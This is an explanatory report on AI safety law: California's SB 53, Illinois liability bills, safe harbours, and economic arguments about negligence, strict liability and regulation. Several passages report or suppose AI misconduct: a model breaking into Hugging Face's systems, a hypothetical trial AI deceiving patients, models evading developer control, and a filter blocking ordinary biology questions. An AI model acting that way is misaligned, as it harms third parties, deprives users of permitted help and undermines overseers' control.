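# Company self-regulation versus legal mandates for AI safety: editorial control, liability and safe harbours

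## The dispute and the legal terms it uses

Companies that train large AI models decide for themselves most of what those models will refuse to do, through training, filters that run alongside the model, and usage rules. The legal name for this power is editorial control. Self-regulation means that a company or an industry sets safety rules for itself and enforces them without legal compulsion. A legal mandate is a safety duty that a statute or regulation imposes and a public authority enforces.

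Until 2025, frontier developers (the companies that train the most powerful models) in the United States worked mostly under rules they wrote themselves. On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, which requires advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had endorsed the bill and urged the state to pass it. People disagree about why a company would ask for a law that binds it, and whether the law adds much to what the company was already doing.

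### A blocked biology question

In 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. When a reporter for a technology newsletter asked it "What is protein?", the system handed the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

Anthropic knew that filter was too broad when it chose it. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it explained that it had blocked almost all biology questions because the model could give real help to somebody developing a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's support pages tie the blocks to its Terms of Service and Usage Policy.

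Users can object only as customers, by complaining or leaving. Complaining sometimes works. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic had also been giving degraded answers, without saying so, to people who wanted help training frontier models, and that it began telling them about the downgrade after a backlash. But Anthropic still decided how to respond to the complaints.

Now suppose a developer makes the opposite mistake and releases a model with no biology filter. Somebody uses it to make a toxin, and people in a town fall ill. They were never customers, so they couldn't have switched to a competitor. Who pays for their treatment depends on a few legal terms, and much of the argument over AI safety laws is about those terms, even when people don't use them.

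### Three claims about the companies

The first claim, which this report calls the shield claim, is that companies back laws such as SB 53 to protect themselves from future liability. The best evidence for it is OpenAI's support in the spring of 2026 for a bill in another state, Illinois SB 3444. That bill would free frontier developers from liability for catastrophes that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in return for very little. OpenAI said the bill reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic campaigned against the bill, so the shield claim needs to be tested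 for each company separately.

People often conflate the shield claim with a charge about competition. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Regulatory capture means shaping government rules to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Sacks's complaint was about damage to startups, which a law could cause without reducing what Anthropic pays in court.

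A critic from the safety side made an argument closer to the shield claim. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked. The AI blogger Zvi concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company's policy team had put its business interests and its political risk ahead of safety. But he thought Anthropic was guarding against a hostile government enforcing rules against it, rather than lawsuits from injured people.

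The second claim, the justification claim, is that a company has a reason to want a law it can point to when refusals annoy users. Refusals lose it goodwill, and answering "the law makes us do this" moves some of the blame onto the legislature. This argument from incentives is plausible enough, but it is weaker for SB 53, because a company can blame a law for a filter only if the law requires the filter. SB 53 instead holds developers to their own commitments and, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out, has no systematic way of checking that they keep them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as transparency rather than direct constraint on what models can do.

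Anthropic therefore could not truthfully have told the reporter that California made it block a question about protein. At most, it could have said that California penalises companies that break their published safety frameworks, but that excuse would be circular because Anthropic wrote its own framework. When Anthropic did defend the biology filter, it cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment and no statute. This is weak evidence against the claim, though it also suggests that an outside authority is useful to cite when customers are annoyed.

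The third claim is that private editorial control is enough, so no law is needed (the sufficiency claim). The closest published argument is a constitutional one. Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that a company's choices about training data, alignment objectives and guardrails are protected expression. In a dispute over a Colorado law, R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* adds that developers make different editorial choices, so the same prompt gets meaningfully different answers on competing products.

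A company's constitutional right to set its own guardrails includes the right to set bad ones, so it does not by itself justify leaving the matter to customer choice. The sufficiency claim also requires that companies have strong enough reasons to set good guardrails, which is a question of fact. Competition plausibly helps the person with the question about protein, who can try another model, but it is much less clear what it does for the town.

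### Who pays, and who has to prove what

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. If a court finds the developer liable, the developer must pay the town's medical bills. This duty doesn't depend on an AI statute. The policy writer Dean Ball explained in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort law, the body of law on civil wrongs, applies unless a statute displaces it. In California, people are generally liable for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". Such a rule is meant to give injured people some recourse and everyone else a reason to be careful, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of an AI bill.

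That Californian rule is a negligence rule, so a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The townspeople would have to show, for instance, that the developer skipped a test for dangerous biology that a careful company would have run, and that skipping it led to their injuries. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for those injuries however careful it had been, even if its filters were the best anyone knew how to build.

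Whether strict liability or negligence should govern AI is a core dispute, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The law professor Ryan Calo told the outlet that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Product law may also help the townspeople less than they would hope. Ball notes that American courts held manufacturers strictly liable for defective designs for several decades, but that in 1998 influential guidance for judges moved design cases towards weighing risks against usefulness, which is closer to negligence. For now, a court would therefore be more likely to apply negligence to the town's case.

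Much therefore depends on the standard of care, the level of precaution a court treats as reasonable. A court might decide, for example, that a careful developer would not release a model with expert-level biology skills without a tested filter, but nobody can be sure of that in advance. Ball writes that lawyers have struggled to pin down a standard of care for ordinary software, and Axios makes a similar point about AI, where norms are still forming.

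A law like SB 53 can affect liability even though it creates no right to sue over harm. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The law also makes companies publish their safety policies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that these policies could later help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. A developer that followed its policies can show them to the jury in its defense, but if it ignored them, plaintiffs can use them as strong evidence against it.

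As early as 2024, Anthropic listed "clarifying the standard of care" among the benefits of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The stated purpose was to deter harm, though the comment could also support the shield claim, since a known standard is easier to meet. But SB 1047 would have tied a company's liability to the quality of its safety protocol, which a company seeking only protection would probably not have wanted.

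Legislatures that want to reduce liability can use several kinds of safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, a developer that publishes a safety plan might no longer have to compensate people its system harms. Safe harbours differ in how much they limit an injured party's legal claim.

Immunity protects developers most because it bars the claim outright. If a statute made developers of certified models immune, a judge would dismiss the town's suit without considering how well the filter worked. With an affirmative defence, the suit goes ahead, and the developer defeats or reduces the claim by proving certain facts, such as that an approved auditor had certified the model before the poisoning. A rebuttable presumption protects the developer less. The court assumes that a compliant developer took reasonable care, but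 the townspeople can still win by showing that its engineers knew the filter missed common toxins and released the model anyway. The same evidence might not help them against an affirmative defence if certification is the only fact the developer has to prove.

In practice, these labels are used loosely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of SB 813, a 2025 bill under which private bodies would certify AI models, introduces the bill as a grant of "civil immunity". Yet the operative clause made certification an affirmative defence, with an exception for intentional misconduct. Committee staff were wary of immunity, arguing that it weakens the incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce, which shows that business lobbies do not always support liability protections.

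Statutes can also remove a defence. California's AB 316, discussed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, was drafted to stop defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the developer could not use that defence against the town's suit.

The last term, preemption, means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress passed an AI safety statute that preempted state rules, a developer might no longer have to follow SB 53. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden certain state laws, including some of California's. Whether that amounts to a liability shield depends on which state laws are overridden. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft preserved "the role of state common law on liability", meaning the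 judge-made rules under which the townspeople would sue. Zvi reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but was not satisfied, because he thought the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify overriding the states. If Cimino's description is right, the draft would have displaced some state safety mandates but still allowed the townspeople to sue.

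### Three meanings of "safe harbour"

Companies and their critics argue mostly about safe harbours that protect developers from lawsuits, and "safe harbour" on its own usually means this kind of protection. The term is also used for two other arrangements.

One kind of safe harbour protects outside researchers from the companies whose models they test, so the developer gives up some of its power to act against them. A researcher who tries to trick a model into giving weapons advice may be breaking the company's usage rules, and could lose the account or be taken to court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for such third-party evaluators because their work can reveal information beyond what developers choose to disclose.

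The other reduces the penalty when a company reports its own violation. For example, a developer that missed a deadline for reporting an incident might pay a smaller fine if it told the regulator before anyone else noticed. This would not affect the town's claim for compensation. A politician who promises "a safe harbour for AI" could mean any of these, and a company might lobby hard for one and oppose another.

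### Mandates and shields come separately

A law can impose safety duties on AI companies without giving them legal protection in return. SB 53 imposes duties backed by civil penalties. The office of its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, stated that it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, and it was not written to protect companies from existing liability either. The people in the poisoned town would sue under the same general law as before, perhaps with a few more documents to use.

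Illinois SB 3444 does nearly the reverse. A developer would qualify for protection by posting its safety and transparency plans, provided it had not caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Munis found no measure in the bill for enforcing the plan. Anat Lior, a law professor who works on AI liability, told her that intent or recklessness is an unusual test for very dangerous activities, where the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter. A developer that was merely careless would owe the town nothing, so long as the harm was large enough to count as a catastrophe. OpenAI, however, told CBS News that it wanted a framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York, which would strengthen developers' duties somewhat.

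Other bills combine the pieces differently. Illinois SB 3261, which Anthropic preferred, would require published safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties, like the people in the town, to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A company's support for "AI regulation" is therefore weak evidence for the shield claim unless we know how the particular bill would affect the townspeople's lawsuit.

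## Economic theory: when voluntary care, liability and regulation reduce risk

Economists who study accidents mostly ask what would have made the injurer more careful beforehand. In the case of the poisoned town, they would ask whether the developer had enough reason to buy a biology filter before anybody fell ill. The developer might buy one because it fears a lawsuit, because a statute requires it, or voluntarily.

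In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Liability rules can have unexpected effects, so some arithmetic is useful before applying these factors to AI.

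### The price of a filter

Suppose that each year the developer's model has a 1% chance of helping somebody cause $10 billion of harm. On average, that is $100 million of harm a year. A filter costing $30 million a year would halve the chance and save society an average of $50 million a year. That is more than the filter costs, so the developer ought to buy it.

These numbers are invented, and the example is simplified. It assumes that the developer cares only about expected profit, carries no insurance and loses no customers after a disaster. It also assumes that every victim sues, courts make no mistakes and everybody knows the probabilities. The last assumption is probably the least realistic for frontier AI. The developer has $4 billion to lose, and bankruptcy wipes out whatever it owes beyond that.

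With no liability or mandate, the filter only adds cost, so the developer skips it. Under strict liability, the developer has a 1% chance of losing $4 billion, an expected loss of $40 million. The filter would reduce that expected loss by $20 million but cost $30 million, so the developer still skips it.

Now suppose the rule is negligence, and courts have made clear that reasonable care requires this filter. The developer again expects to lose $40 million without the filter, but owes nothing if it has one, even if the disaster happens. It therefore pays $30 million to save $40 million. The developer installs the filter under negligence, the rule that sounds more lenient, because doing so ends its liability altogether, while under strict liability the filter only makes a payout less likely.

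Shavell (2005) showed in *Liability for Accidents* that, in general, when a firm can't pay for all the harm it might do, its incentive to take care weakens under strict liability, but under negligence it doesn't weaken until the firm's assets are well below the harm. In this example, developers with more than $6 billion to lose would install the filter under strict liability, and those with more than $3 billion would install it under negligence. Developers with less than $3 billion wouldn't install it under either rule, but a regulator could still require it before the model goes on sale.

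### Why a careful company might want its rivals bound

A developer might also buy the filter because customers will pay for it. In his 2005 survey, Shavell showed that this happens when the customers are the people at risk and can see how dangerous each firm's product is. They then treat the danger as part of the price, so the careful firm wins sales. If they know only the industry's average danger, no firm can charge more for being careful, so none spends anything on care.

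The town is worse placed than either group of customers because its residents aren't buying anything. Say two developers sell similar models and one adds the filter. It spends $30 million more than its rival, and some of its users leave because they get more refusals when they ask about protein. The careful developer can then drop the filter or keep it and shrink. Keeping it does little for the town if more people use the unfiltered model instead. This is a problem for the claim that private editorial control is enough.

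A mandate that covers both developers removes the rival's advantage, so a developer that would prefer to be careful has a reason to support one apart from avoiding lawsuits. Liability could also remove that advantage, but only if both developers have enough to lose. A rival with $1 billion would expect to pay $10 million under the clear negligence rule and would skip the filter.

The same numbers are also consistent with David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture. A $30 million filter is much harder for a startup to afford than for a large company. A cynical large company would therefore lobby for the same mandate as a conscientious one, and we can't tell from the economics which kind Anthropic is.

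A company can also contribute to harm through competition without being liable for it. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois immunity bill, describes such a case in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). In his example, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI hurries in response and releases something that hurts people. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm. A Californian mandate wouldn't slow the Chinese labs either, so the competition argument supports a mandate only to the extent that it applies to the relevant rivals.

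### Four factors applied to frontier AI

Shavell's first factor is who knows more about the risk. His *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the example of somebody chopping down a tree that might hit a neighbour's garage. No regulator could know much about that tree, so it makes sense to leave the decision to the person felling it and make them pay for mistakes. Regulators are more likely to have the advantage when assessing a risk takes medical or ecological expertise.

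Frontier developers know their own models better than any agency does, and Weil relies on this when he argues for liability. But they don't always know what their models are doing. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A government may also know things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to make toxins. So although developers probably know best how to build a filter that stops models from helping such groups, they may not know best how much it is needed. Shavell found that when firms underestimate a danger the regulator understands, regulation can correct the mistake.

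The leading companies can pay more than the $4 billion in the example. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, that the main AI developers and their cloud partners are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer with $100 billion to lose would buy the filter under either strict liability or negligence. But Weil also considers a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that developer could pay for only a tenth of it. He adds that a disaster might be bad enough to stop the courts from working at all. As far as ability to pay is concerned, liability looks adequate for ordinary harms but not for the worst ones.

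The developer might also escape a lawsuit because nobody can prove its model was involved. The poisoner may have used three different models, or deleted the conversations. In the example, once the chance that the developer has to pay falls below 75%, its expected liability is less than the $30 million cost of the filter, so even a clear negligence rule no longer gives it a financial reason to install one. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than the effects of carbon emissions, though not perfectly traceable. That seems right for a hacked company with server logs, but less certain for a toxin.

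Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts examine a developer's conduct only after somebody gets hurt, whereas inspectors have to examine it every year. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* treats this difference as built into the two systems. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a $100 million trial costs an average of only $1 million a year. The saving matters less for frontier AI than for an activity like driving, since inspectors would have only a handful of companies to visit.

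Together, the factors favour regulation for catastrophic risks and liability for smaller harms that victims can trace. Shavell similarly thought that, across the economy as a whole, liability suited the typical accident between private parties, while the state should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. He wasn't writing about AI, but a model that can help people make toxins seems to belong with those hazardous activities, as a chemical plant does.

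### Requiring a minimum and keeping liability

Legislatures can combine liability with regulation. Shavell's formal model considers people whose accidents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and only they know how much harm they might do. A regulator who can't tell them apart has to set one standard for everybody. If regulation is used alone, the best standard requires each person to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safest and too little for the most dangerous.

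If everybody has $80,000 in assets and faces a 90% chance of a lawsuit after an accident, liability alone works better than the $86.12 standard alone. Combining the two works better still, with the required minimum lowered to $70. This minimum affects only people who would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the others already spend more to avoid paying damages. But if assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit to 50%, liability is too weak to make anybody spend more than the standard requires, so the best minimum is again $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

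Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that firms are too poor to pay or might escape a lawsuit. Their firm has a different problem, which is that it doesn't know what level of care a court will later call reasonable. It chooses its level of care, x, to minimise

C(x) + R(x)A(x)

where C is the cost of care, A is the expected harm from accidents and R is the chance that a court will find the care inadequate. Extra care reduces both A and R. If the firm has a fairly good idea of the standard, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing in court, so it tends to do more than is worthwhile. If it has very little idea, extra care hardly changes that chance, and it tends to do too little. In the 1987 working paper of the same title, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen gave genetic engineering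 as an example of a technology so new that nobody could predict the standard.

Frontier AI is in much the same position. If the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that a court would expect the filter, its expected liability without the filter falls from $40 million to $20 million, and it no longer buys the filter. A statute that makes the filter a legal minimum removes this doubt. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that, with liability in place, the minimum should be lower than it would be under regulation alone. They also warned legislators that a minimum makes things worse when firms already overspend on care because they fear the courts.

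In both models, firms that comply with regulation can still be held liable, and the benefit of combining regulation with liability depends on this. Kolstad and colleagues assumed that a court could require more than the regulator did, and Shavell noted that, as a general legal principle, meeting a regulation doesn't protect a firm from liability.

### Cheap shields and expensive ones

Suppose a legislature offers complete immunity to any developer that publishes a safety report, and the report costs $1 million. The developer publishes the report and skips the $30 million filter, because it no longer expects to pay the town anything. Compared with the clear negligence rule, the developer is $29 million a year better off, and the expected harm doubles from $50 million to $100 million.

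The result is different if the developer gets immunity only by installing the filter and having somebody competent check that it works. The developer then pays $30 million, plus the cost of the check, to avoid $40 million of expected liability, so it buys the filter as long as the check costs less than $10 million. A safe harbour can therefore make people safer than plain strict liability, under which the same developer skipped the filter.

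But a liability shield for installing the filter doesn't reward any further precautions. Suppose the developer could also spend $5 million a year on staff to review the conversations that the filter flags, which would cut the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.3%. The regulator hasn't thought of this, so it isn't on the list of required precautions. Society would gain $20 million a year. A strictly liable developer that already had the filter would hire the staff because they would save it $8 million (0.2% of $4 billion). An immune developer would save nothing by hiring them, so it would have no financial reason to do so.

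Negligence law is less predictable than a statutory safe harbour with a fixed list of precautions. If courts require only the filter, a developer that has it does not reduce its liability by also hiring the reviewers. But a judge or jury can decide after harm occurs that a careful company would have hired them, and a developer that expects this has a reason to hire them. The safe harbour rules out such a decision until someone updates the list.

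The table compares the rules for the developer with $4 billion to lose, assuming the reviewers are useful only with the filter.

| Rule | Filter | Reviewers | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability and no mandate | No | No | $100 million |
| Strict liability alone | No | No | $100 million |
| Negligence, with the filter as the clear standard | Yes | No | $50 million |
| Immunity for a $1 million report | No | No | $100 million |
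| Immunity for a verified filter | Yes | No | $50 million |
| Filter mandate plus strict liability | Yes | Yes | $30 million |

The comparison slightly favours the last row, which assumes that the regulator chose a good filter. If the filter reduced the risk by only a tenth, the mandate would prevent $10 million of harm a year at a cost of $30 million, a net loss of $20 million.

### The case for strict liability

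Weil thinks strict liability should be the main way of governing AI. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, so meeting a list of precautions isn't enough. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he objected that the bill made developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions it specified. He wanted them to look for whatever would make their systems safer, including measures no regulator had thought of.

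Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model. Under negligence, a developer that uses the filter pays nothing for the remaining $50 million of expected harm. Suppose the model is worth $60 million a year to the developer and its users. The developer releases it because care costs only $30 million, although the total cost, including harm to the town, is $80 million. A strictly liable developer with enough money to cover the damage would count the full $80 million and hold the model back. Shavell describes this as negligence failing to control the level of an activity, as opposed to the care people take while doing it.

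Liability works less well when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes. Weil accepts this, and wants courts to award punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' losses) in cases that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe while they still have the money. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking a risky drug, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive an extra $20 million. Weil would also add insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

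This approach is clever, but it depends on near misses. Weil concedes that if developers expect no small disasters before a large one, they have little reason to worry about punitive damages. He also acknowledges that courts normally require malice or recklessness to award them and are reluctant to make them many times larger than the victims' losses. Estimating the 0.2% risk would be very hard, though he points out that regulators have to guess at the same risks before anything has gone wrong.

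American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. According to Weil, an activity usually qualifies if it is uncommon and poses a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care. He thinks training the largest models meets both conditions. A court might be less sure that it is uncommon if it considered how many people use the models instead of how few companies train them.

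Porcaro makes the same argument from more recent events, using the older word "ultrahazardous". OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, which led to at least four breaches of outside systems. He argues that safeguards for such models will always be imperfect, so developers should pay when they fail, and juries shouldn't have to work through cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was. He admits that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for physical injury and property damage, while the OpenAI breaches exposed data. The poisoned townspeople would have physical injuries, but they would still have to convince a court that the developer's activity was the dangerous one, when somebody else made the toxin.

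Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, largely because of cases in which somebody misuses a model. For example, a model might help a beginner learn programming so well that the beginner can steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Almost nobody would want the developer to pay for the theft just because its model was good for teaching. He worries that under strict liability developers would withhold useful abilities, because they would pay for the harm while much of the benefit went to other people. Weil replies that governments can subsidise those benefits directly and needn't give developers a hidden subsidy by letting them impose risks on strangers.

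Ramakrishnan has the better argument about the programming tutor, but it has less force for expert help with toxins, where the possible harm is much larger and a developer can restrict access without giving up most of the model's value. Weil's proposal is also narrower than the rule Ramakrishnan attacks, since his comments on SB 1047 limited strict liability to harms arising from the inherently dangerous nature of the systems. In practice, Ramakrishnan's negligence rule is closer to strict liability than its name suggests, because it would let a jury find negligence from a model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned, which relieves victims of some of the burden of proof. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will suit every kind of AI harm, and the differences between the tutor and toxin cases support their view.

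### Would liability slow software down?

Dean Ball objects more broadly, arguing in Hyperdimensional that American innovation has flourished where the law limits liability. His examples are COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and social media. Software makers have had similar freedom without a special statute because they disclaim responsibility in contracts that users must accept. Ball warned that broad tort liability could bring software's growth "to a dramatic halt".

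Ball's examples show that protected industries can thrive, but they don't show that protection was the cause. Legislators may have protected technologies they already expected to succeed. Vaccines and rocket launches also need government approval, so they are better examples of a liability shield in exchange for regulation than of leaving companies alone. Contracts can't settle the town's case, because its residents never agreed to any terms of service. Ball himself asked what should happen to third parties harmed by an AI system, and doubted that AI should keep software's traditional protection.

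The economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer give a better basis for his worry in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009). They start from the fact that courts make mistakes. Suppose that after a disaster, courts wrongly blame a developer that had the filter 20% of the time, which adds $4 million a year to its costs. If courts made no mistakes, a model that earns $32 million before safety costs would be worth releasing, because the filter costs $30 million. The mistakes raise the total to $34 million, so releasing the model would lose money. If the model would also have brought large benefits to people who don't pay for it, society loses those too.

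Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a safe harbour. But the regulator in their model first gathers information about how risky firms are and sets standards based on it, which doesn't happen when a firm gets immunity for a $1 million report.

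### The testing problem

Liability can also discourage a developer from finding out how dangerous its model is. If a test shows that the model helps with toxins, the result is evidence that the developer knew, and a plaintiff's lawyers can ask for it. Without a test, the lawyers have to persuade a jury that a careful company would have run one. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" because it can discourage this testing when the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

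Suppose juries would find a developer negligent half the time if it had neither tested its model nor installed the filter, and every time if its own tests had revealed the danger and it did nothing. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay $20 million a year. A developer that tests and finds the danger has to buy the $30 million filter or expect to pay $40 million. Finding the danger raises its costs by at least $10 million a year, so a developer interested only in money would rather not test.

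Courts could remove this advantage by reliably treating a failure to test as negligence, but that requires a settled standard, which AI doesn't yet have. Strict liability helps somewhat because the developer pays whether or not it knew of the risk, but test results could still help victims prove that the model contributed to their injuries. Under Weil's punitive damages proposal, lawyers could also use the results to show the size of a catastrophic risk, since the developer's own estimate would be excellent evidence.

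Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would solve the problem. He wants government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models' risks properly. A developer that must test its models can't save money by staying ignorant of their risks, although it may still prefer an easy test.

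## Legal texts: what frontier AI laws require and what protection they give companies

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's SB 53, including its central requirement that each large developer follow a safety framework it wrote itself. None of the three states protects developers from lawsuits in return.

### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup with an equally dangerous model would have to publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but it wouldn't need a safety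 framework. David Sacks's complaint about damage to startups is therefore fairly weak when applied to this law.

The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
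- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

If the poisoner's toxin seriously injured 40 people in the town, the incident itself would fall below the threshold, though the same model might well pose a risk of injuring 60. The law excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, so it doesn't cover an explanation of protein.

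### A promise the state can enforce

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. The topics include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. No clause requires any particular mitigation, such as a biology filter or training a model to refuse certain requests.

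Suppose one developer writes that it won't release a model with expert-level biology skills unless a filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Another writes that senior staff will review the test results and apply whatever safeguards they consider appropriate. Both have described an approach, but if the first developer releases the model with a filter that blocks only 90%, California can fine it for breaking its framework. It is hard to imagine how the second developer could break its own. So a company worried about fines has a reason to promise as little as possible, although a vague framework may embarrass the company when journalists compare it with a competitor's.

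The first developer could also lower its target to 90%. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the statute sets no test for whether the justification is good.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. A developer that promised the $30 million-a-year filter from the earlier example and never installed it would save far more than one maximum fine. The statute doesn't specify whether each day or each model counts as a separate violation. For a company with billions in revenue, bad publicity and having the broken promise used against it in a lawsuit probably matter more than the fine.

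### Reports and whistleblowers

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

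Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and covers four kinds of incident. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if somebody is hurt or killed. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the breach exposed data but apparently injured nobody. OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it under this definition unless the model had also deceived its developer in that way.

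Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the townspeople couldn't get one that way. They could, however, demand the developer's own records after suing.

Employees who assess or manage the risk of these incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a violation. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. SB 53 itself authorizes no other private lawsuits.

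### Two clauses that look like safe harbours

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer announced that its filter stopped 99% of dangerous requests, and better tests later put the figure at 90%, it would escape a fine if its original testing had been sensible. The exemption applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements, so a developer that broke its framework in good faith could still be fined. It also wouldn't protect the developer from a lawsuit by the town.

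The other clause lets a developer meet California's incident-reporting requirements by opting to follow a federal rule instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule for this purpose if it is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal rule also breaks California law. The clause reduces paperwork but has no effect on compensation.

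The key provision for judging whether the act shields companies from liability is near its end, where the legislature wrote that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment replacing most of it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the amendment aligned the act with SB 53.

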